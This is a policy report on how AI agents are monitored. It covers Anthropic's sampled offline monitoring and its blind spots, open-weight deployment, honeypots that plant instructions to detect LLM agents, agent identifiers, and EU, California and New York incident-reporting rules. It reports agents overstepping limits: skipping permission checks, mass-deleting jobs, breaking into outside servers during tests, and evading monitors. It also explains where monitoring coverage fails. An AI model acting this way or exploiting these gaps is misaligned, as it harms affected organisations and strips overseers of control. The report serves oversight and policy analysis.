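These rates can greatly affect the chance of noticing a single bad action. Suppose an agent copies a password it has no right to, and the evidence is visible in ten exchanges before the session ends. If the system samples exchanges independently, the chance that it reads at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, at the 25% rate, and 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%, at the 0.2% rate. The chance is higher in a longer session because more exchanges contain the evidence, but at the lower rate it would take about 350 exchanges to reach 50%.

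Each monitor flagged around 1% of the traffic it read. A second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the full-context monitor, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week by hand. The second stage also discarded the monitor's flags for two important incidents, in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Neither incident reached a researcher through the system, probably because Anthropic had tuned the second stage to look for its six high-risk pathways.

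### Can partial coverage be enough?

Anthropic argued in April that its monitoring did not have to catch every attempt at serious harm, because a model that made one attempt would probably make more. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attempt is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, where it is about 37% for large *n*. The other 63% is the chance that the model never tries or tries at least twice.

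The 63% is less reassuring than it looks, because it combines about 37% for never trying with only 26% for trying twice or more. Among cases where the model tries at all, it tries just once in about 58% (37 ÷ 63). That share is even higher for a model that tries less often. It falls to about 16% for a model that averages three attempts, so the argument is much stronger for models that try often. Anthropic also makes an exception for an attack that alters the model or its instructions to prevent later attacks, since such a model might need only one attack.

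The gaps are also not all random. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the uses that escape monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring system. It withheld the details from the public version to keep them out of search results and training data. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the system's most important weaknesses, the model did not name these, and the company thought it unlikely to exploit them competently unless told about them.

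A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) pointed out that this is not very comforting, because the worst known weaknesses are more serious than anything the tester found. He also criticised Anthropic for excluding steps in which the agent uses no tools. Anthropic treats these steps as unable to do harm directly, but an agent could use them to plan or to persuade someone. Mowshowitz would give every output at least a small random chance of review. This would cost little and mean that no activity was sure to stay private, although a very low review rate would rarely catch an act that happened only once.

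### What changed by August

Anthropic's next full risk report, published on 14 August, described much the same sampling rates, but the full-context monitor was now a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that monitor read roughly half of the text from common agent programs at some point. The system did not cover some non-coding work, though Anthropic kept logs of most of it.

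In the report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment to "low" in August. The rating had been "very low but not negligible" in February and "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April. Anthropic cited the summer's cybersecurity incidents, but said its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The change therefore reflected less confidence in those arguments, not a calculation that monitoring had become worse.

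The report describes an incident that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and staff found out when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. At the time of the report, its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its most sensitive clusters.

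The gap was larger for tests and training. The April system did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Training had its own monitors, and Anthropic logged most evaluations, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins during tests.

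On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most capable models. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. For higher-risk training tasks, it adapted the live blocking system it had introduced for tests. The system needed adapting because if being caught lowers a model's reward, training may teach the model to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

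In the longer term, Anthropic aims to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and has AI systems search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. It plans to get there by the time its models can greatly speed up AI research. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic is close.

### The contractor traffic

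A developer can also be wrong about what its safeguards cover. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and judge their answers, and uses this feedback in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not screen any traffic on the platforms these contractors used. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

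The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the filters would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts from this traffic. Nobody could have told from the alerts alone whether the contractors were behaving well or the filters were not running.

Anthropic could investigate because it still had the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

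So the failure probably did little damage. It matters more as evidence of how well Anthropic knew its own safeguards. The February risk report did not cover the contractor platforms, and Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the biological and chemical weapons risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also concluded there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

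For eleven months, Anthropic was mistaken about where these filters were running. The filters were meant to prevent misuse, not to detect agents seeking power, but a monitor for agents depends on the same kind of settings. A published coverage rate therefore shows what share of the traffic the developer believes its monitor covers, which may differ from the actual share.

### What outsiders can judge

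*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), critiques both companies' reporting. Its main conclusion is that outsiders cannot assess how effective either system is overall from what the companies have made public.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the sort of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI also points out that agreement between OpenAI's monitors and employees' reports is weak evidence that the monitors work if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

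GovAI makes five recommendations. The table compares them with the figures OpenAI gave in March and those in Anthropic's 2026 risk reports.

| GovAI's recommendation | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share of outputs monitored in each type of use | Over 99.9% of standard internal coding | Sampling rates for several types of internal traffic |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | No figure | Four out of five in a small test in April |
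| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No figure | No figure in April |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Monitor reviews sessions within 30 minutes of their end | No figure in April |
| Make synthetic attacks resemble real ones | A sabotage test that OpenAI considers easier than real use | A mix of artificial attacks and real transcripts of reckless behaviour |

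The second recommendation would probably add the most, and Anthropic has begun to follow it. In the April test, staff inserted five transcripts from an exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, and the second stage passed four of them on to researchers. Five is far too few to give a reliable rate. By Mowshowitz's reading of further results in the August report, the second stage reduced false alarms about 185-fold but also discarded most of the real attacks in two of the tests. The first stage's results alone would have made the system look much better than it was.

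The missing escalation figures also matter because Anthropic said in April that it had not evaluated how well its investigations identify misaligned behaviour. It expected them to catch blatant cases but not necessarily subtle ones.

Publishing more details about monitoring could show a model where nobody is looking. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of specific weaknesses, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall share of attacks that reach a reviewer, which would give a model little help in evading detection. Companies can also show sensitive material to outsiders in confidence. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic planned to give some external reviewers the text it had removed from its April report.

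Anthropic had a Claude model with access to internal messages and documents review the draft of the August report. The review called the misalignment section largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment entirely, when it could have left out only the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the report but had not done so.

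Even so, outsiders know far more about these two companies than about their competitors. GovAI was not aware of any other developer that had published information about its offline monitoring. The others include Google, Meta, xAI and every Chinese developer. Some of them may well monitor their own agents, but outsiders have no coverage rates, alert counts or test results to judge by.

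## Who can watch models that run outside the developer's systems?

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their models only because the models run on computers that the companies can access. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run their own copy. The developer receives no prompts, outputs or logs from these copies, and it usually doesn't know who is running them.

### What the developer loses

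*Silent Brothers*, a study by the internet-scanning company Censys and SentinelLABS, a security company's research team, compares model weights to ordinary software files. People can copy, compress and retrain them, and build them into products that the developer will never see. If someone uses a copy for crime, or a copy takes access it wasn't given, the developer has no account to suspend.

The developer also can't enforce refusals, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Some models refuse little to begin with. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, a series of tasks in cyberattack and biology that could be misused, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

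Faults are also harder to fix when a model runs outside the developer's systems. When OpenAI found its internal coding agents trying to get around restrictions, it reworded their instructions and the behaviour became less frequent. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, yet Gemma 2 was still the third most common model family in scans that SentinelLABS and Censys ran for most of that year.

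### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December the overall open-weight leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow until the next open-weight release. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

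The gap in cybersecurity matters more for power-seeking, since breaking into a system is one way to gain unauthorized access. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

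Some of these estimates may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on.

A model that is half a year behind is still quite capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. If the cyber gap stays at six or seven months, then around March or April 2027 people should be able to download a model with the hacking abilities that OpenAI reported for Astra in September, and run it without OpenAI's monitors.

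### How much use is there?

Nobody has a reliable count of the copies in use. Download figures don't provide one, because a single download can serve thousands of people or sit unused on a disk.

Some hosted traffic is measurable. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many different models, publishes usage rankings. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August had open weights. The rankings leave out customers who go straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they are weak evidence about the market as a whole. Mozilla also surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

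The best data on self-hosted models come from servers left open to the internet. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, accepts connections only from that machine by default, but changing one setting exposes it to everyone. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a little over 30% of them were in China.

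That total includes every server seen at any time in those months, and 36% of them appeared only once. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports far fewer public servers, about 10,600 in September 2025, of which about 1,500 answered a test prompt. Most exposed servers run models far smaller than the leading ones. But nearly half of the 175,108 were set up to call tools, so the models on them could act as agents.

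These scans don't detect properly configured servers, so they undercount self-hosted models. They probably miss most of the models that companies run for their own staff.

Other agents can also take over and use exposed servers. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that looked for exposed models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency.

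### Who could see what

When a company runs an open-weight model through a commercial host, the host receives the prompts and outputs and could monitor them much as OpenAI monitors its API. But the host has less reason to, because it didn't train the model and may not be able to correct a bad tendency in it. A customer it suspends can also often rent the same model from a competitor. The original developer learns of a problem only if the host or the customer reports it.

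On private hardware, the owner can record everything, including the model's full chain of thought and the effect of each action. That is more than OpenAI or Anthropic can see of most customers' agents, so a careful company running its own model could be very well placed to catch it overstepping. But when the owner is misusing the model, the person who holds the record is the one doing the harm. Outsiders may not be able to identify that person. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the exposed servers, depending on the method.

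When an open-source agent program calls a closed model, the model's developer receives only what the program sends it, and the rest of the record stays on the user's computer, as with other coding agents. The developer can refuse further requests, but the user controls the program, including its permission checks and memory, and can often switch to a different model partway through a task. Each developer then has only part of the session. If the second model runs on the user's own machine, the record of the rest of the session may exist only there.

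| Arrangement | Who can read prompts and outputs | Who can see the agent's effects on its own computer | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a commercial host | Host and customer | Customer | Host and customer |
| Open-weight model on private hardware | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Open-source agent program calling a closed model | Closed model's developer and user | User | User; the developer can cut off its model |
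| Open-weight model in isolated hardware on a host | Customer | Customer | Host and customer |

The last row covers hosts that have made themselves unable to read the traffic. Some processors can keep a customer's data in a protected area that the host's staff and operating system cannot read, and encrypt the data whenever it leaves. Before sending anything, the customer's computer checks a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running there (remote attestation). Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature, and Apple has used a system with similar aims, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a host compute on data without ever decrypting it, but it needs far more computation.

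A company that hosts models on isolated hardware still knows who is paying, how much computing they use and when. It could also run a monitor inside the protected area that releases only a warning, and attestation could prove to outsiders that the monitor was there. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report on detecting hacking agents, consider attestation by providers technically feasible in controlled cloud settings but not yet widely deployed. Getting customers to accept such a monitor is the harder problem, because someone who rents isolated hardware to run an open-weight model generally chooses the software and has little reason to include a monitor that reports to others.

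### Checks by cloud companies

An agent with its own copy of a capable model needs a powerful computer to run it, and renting one leaves records. SentinelLABS traced about 32% of the exposed servers to the largest cloud companies, which can shut a server down or revoke a customer's credentials. Another 32% were on home and telecom networks, where often only the owner can do either.

One proposal is to make cloud companies verify who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule for foreign customers. It would also have required reports on some large training runs. Cloud companies could also monitor workloads without reading the data. The number of chips in use, the hours they run and the traffic between them can suggest whether a customer is training a large model.

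These signals are much less useful for spotting someone who runs a finished model. By Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on a single server scores only ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below it. A cloud company might be unable to tell a server running a rogue agent from one running a small firm's chatbot. Reading the workload would help but would break the confidentiality that many customers pay for.

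Identity checks also depend on the agent, or whoever is behind it, opening a new account. An agent that already manages a company's cloud systems could start extra servers under an account that has passed the checks. The company would be more likely to notice than the cloud provider, partly because the company gets the bill.

### Identifiers for agents

Websites usually can't tell which program is contacting them or who is responsible for it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving each agent a persistent identifier and a description of who runs it and what it may do, and having a trusted registry confirm both. They recommend starting with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

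In their example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and presents an identifier that permits it only to submit claims. If the agent also asks for the patient's past insurance records, the insurer can see that the request exceeds the agent's permissions, block it and call the hospital. This approach is unusually well suited to the definition of power-seeking as exceeding what someone granted, because the agent presents its permissions wherever it acts and an outside party can check them.

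Several partial systems for identifying agents exist. Microsoft's Entra identifies agents within one organisation and flags unusual behaviour. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth lets a website confirm which organisation operates an agent, but not which of that organisation's agents is making the request. Competing standards don't yet work together. Identifiers are also weaker when an agent uses an ordinary web browser, because its activity may look just like a person's.

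The main objection to agent identifiers is that the most worrying agents won't have them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect most agents that run on attackers' own models to be unidentified. They reply that a missing identifier can itself be a warning sign, but this works only if nearly all legitimate agents have one. Suppose a million legitimate agents and 100 rogue ones visit a bank's systems, and no rogue agent has an identifier. If half the legitimate agents have identifiers, only 0.02% of the unidentified visitors are rogue. If 99% have them, the share rises to about 1%, which a security team could act on. Reaching that level would require many businesses to disclose who runs their agents and what for, and some of that information is personal or commercially sensitive.

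### Decoy servers

Security teams have long studied attackers with honeypots, decoy systems that have no legitimate users, so almost any visit is suspicious. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted the idea to AI for Palisade Research. They set up vulnerable-looking servers at ten internet addresses in various countries, gave them sensitive-sounding names and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

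The servers sort their visitors with two tests. First, they hide instructions in the text a visitor sees, telling it to do something unrelated to the attack. A conventional bot can't understand these instructions, so a visitor that follows them is either a person or a language model. The second test measures how quickly the visitor replies. In trials, agents built on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas people needed longer to read and type. The servers classify a visitor that passes the first test as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed one if it also replies quickly.

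| Count taken | Attempts recorded | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After about three months | 8,130,731 | 8 | Not given |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | Over 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The later figures come from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, and from Mittelsteadt and colleagues. By early 2026 there had been about one potential agent for every 1.5 million attempts. All 14 detections on the December dashboard came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents. At least one early detection was probably a person who happened to follow the instructions.

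These results don't show that hacking agents were this rare everywhere, because the decoys covered a tiny part of the internet and attracted mostly opportunistic attacks on low-value targets. The first test also depends on agents obeying instructions that a stranger has planted in text they read, a weakness developers are trying to remove. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to this kind of hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. More than four million attempts after December produced no new detection, which could mean that agents were still rare or that newer ones were ignoring the planted instructions.

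Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest decoys better suited to catching power-seeking agents, such as fake cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets or computing clusters, since an agent trying to sustain itself would need the real ones. A company can also place a decoy file on its own network that none of its agents has permission to open. Any agent that opens the file has exceeded its permissions, whichever model it uses and wherever that model runs. This seems more promising than placing decoys on the open internet, because the company knows what its agents were allowed to do. On the internet, researchers would still have to work out whether an agent was acting on its own or for a person, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

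Realistic decoys can be expensive, and capable attackers often recognise decoys. But people are easier to fool than one might expect. In the largest study Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 professional testers interacted with decoys on a network, even when the researchers had warned them that decoys were present.

Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes a more active approach. The foundation recently began scanning the internet every day for exposed copies of 15 programs that let language models carry out attacks. Like the Ollama scans, these scans find only operators who have left their servers open.

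### Websites, banks and network defenders

The organisations that an agent contacts can read their own logs without the model developer's help. Outsiders can sometimes use such records too. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans in a web security service's records that may have come from agents. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) describes activity by a swarm of agents linked to OpenAI as fully traceable through public records. Those agents were linked to a closed developer, but the method would work just as well for an open-weight model.

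Banks are well placed to notice an agent that tries to acquire money, because rules already require them to identify their customers and look for suspicious transfers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest extending these rules so that banks also verify which person is responsible for an agent. An agent that uses its owner's login would be harder to catch, since its payments would appear to come from the owner.

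Security teams already receive more alerts than they can handle. One study cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues found that their operations centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% unreviewed. AI can help. In one exercise, a partly autonomous assistant halved the alerts that people had to review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. But agents often use the same tools as legitimate administrators, so their actions may never raise an alert. Services also tend to trust traffic from home internet connections, where SentinelLABS found many of the exposed models.

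Any one organisation may have too little evidence to recognise a larger operation. In one campaign, attackers used an open DeepSeek model for reconnaissance and Claude for the harder steps, so Anthropic could see only part of the work. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want AI developers, cloud companies and others to share warnings through a new international exchange, which was still a proposal when they wrote in May.

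These outside observers can notice an agent only when it does something outside its owner's systems. If an agent on a company's private server quietly gives itself more authority over the company's files and staff accounts, no bank or website will see it, and only the company can catch it.

### The case for releasing weights

When a developer releases a model openly, outsiders can study it directly. They can repeat tests, read all of its reasoning and examine its internal processing without asking permission or relying on the developer's summary. AISI, CAISI and SaferAI have all published findings about Z.ai's models. Governments and nonprofits also test closed models, but the developer can set conditions on that access or withdraw it.

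A hospital or university that runs an open-weight model can do its own monitoring, so it doesn't have to rely on what an AI company chooses to report about itself.

Privacy is another strong argument for open-weight models, because a business that runs one on its own computers sends no data to an AI company and so avoids the dispute over retention. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) adds that users can modify open models for their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

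A research group can establish that a model tends to take access it doesn't need, but studying the model won't show which of its thousands of copies are doing so. Researchers will also have trouble finding out where a dangerous tendency came from if they don't have enough information about the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

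## What are regulators told, and what can they inspect?

The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York give no regulator a direct view of how people and agents use a model. Regulators rely on what developers report or hand over when asked, and on what employees, victims and journalists reveal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where these had affected the EU. A regulator that could search usage records itself would already have had part of the answer.

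### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind today's agents. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now require documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), as the Chinese business outlet Yicai explains (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A Commission spokesman pointed out in September that it can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

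Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that developers must keep under the Act, plus any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. That could include transcripts from a suspected incident. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, which can show what the model tends to do but not what customers' agents have been doing. The Commission has to ask in both cases, so it needs some reason to look. It also can't obtain records that the developer did not keep, as under zero data retention, or never had, as with most use of open-weight models.

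The AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their providers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months and give authorities access to them on request. But the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also usually wouldn't cover a general coding agent.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent these requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered their voluntary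 disclosures insufficient. The Commission has since asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission says it is still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has limited capacity for technical work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

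Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the break-ins that prompted these requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents broke out during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption turns out to be broad, the Commission may have little authority over pre-market testing, where some of the most serious known incidents occurred.

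### What developers have to report

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The requirement applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), depends on harm. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

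- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Most of the power-seeking that developers have documented causes none of these harms. For example, an agent that creates a spare login for itself has not yet harmed anyone, though its developer should want to know about it.

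Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act, though they can also comply in other ways. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, starting when a developer learns its model was involved. They range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to property. Developers have five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks before releasing it (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025).

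The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open what counts as a reportable incident. OpenAI notified the AI Office when its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it filed no formal report about at least two other incidents involving outside websites. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be reading the duty to report narrowly. That reading may be correct. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

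California's law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It lists four kinds:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or injury;
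- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or that damages or destroys property worth over $1 billion. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

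The clause on deception is the only one that doesn't require harm, so it is the most useful for detecting power-seeking early. But it is narrow, and doesn't cover an agent that deceives a customer without interfering with the developer's controls, however determined the deception.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that its broad duties were not specific enough, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it much closer to California's law. The required contents of an incident report, as listed by the insurance publisher IRMI, match California's almost word for word.

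The amendments made New York's law less useful for detecting agents that act on their own. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes an earlier version in which a reportable incident could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this suggested a risk of critical harm. That wording covered an agent that had not yet hurt anyone or deceived its developer. It could also have produced many reports of trivial overstepping, depending on how strictly the state interpreted the risk of critical harm.

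| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million |
| What counts | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Harm above set thresholds, or deception that subverts the developer's controls | Close to California's definition |
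| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Internal use | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to look for incidents | Yes, in general terms | Indirect, through the developer's own published framework | Indirect, as in California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

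The EU can impose by far the largest penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of turnover or €15 million. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, whereas California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. Amendments to New York's bill cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A $1 million fine is unlikely to worry a large AI company much, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general might.

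Thresholds based on training compute also leave gaps. SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, even if those models are very capable. As training becomes more efficient, more of the models worth watching may fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of which models are covered.

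### Does a developer have to look?

SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the law does not set a minimum share of activity that developers must monitor. A company that reads most of its agents' transcripts therefore has more incidents to report, and faces more legal work and embarrassment, than one that monitors little.

The law does have an indirect remedy. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use. They can face a penalty for not following it. But each company writes its own framework, so it can make its promise to monitor vague and therefore easier to keep.

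Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. The state could learn from them about a worrying internal model before anything goes wrong. However, the summaries contain the company's own judgement of the risk, and SB 53 gives the state no power to inspect the transcripts behind that judgement.

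The AI Act's duty to "keep track of" serious incidents is closer to a requirement to look for them. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission's guidance argues that evidence of an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer notices. The Commission therefore expects developers to record relevant information continuously, before any incident occurs. The code also tells signatories to consider outside evidence, such as media reports and research, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. None of these provisions specifies how many transcripts a monitor should read.

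The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Privacy regulators treat data breaches similarly. Developers are more likely to look for incidents and describe them fully if a report does not automatically lead to a fine, but a regulator must still be able to punish a company whose own report reveals serious negligence.

### An agent takes computing power and nobody is hurt

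Suppose an agent gains computing resources that nobody granted it, without hurting anyone, and its developer finds out three weeks later. The delay alone would not break the reporting rules in California or the EU's code, because their deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. Whether the developer has to report the incident depends on how the agent got the resources.

| What the agent did | EU code | California | New York, from 2027 |
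|---|---|---|---|
| Started extra servers openly on its own company's account | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| Disguised the extra work to escape the developer's monitor | Probably not reportable unless it caused serious harm | Reportable by day 36 if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably the same test, with a deadline around day 24 |
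| Broke into another company's servers | Probably reportable by day 26, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Not reportable unless it also deceived its developer as described above | Probably the same as California |

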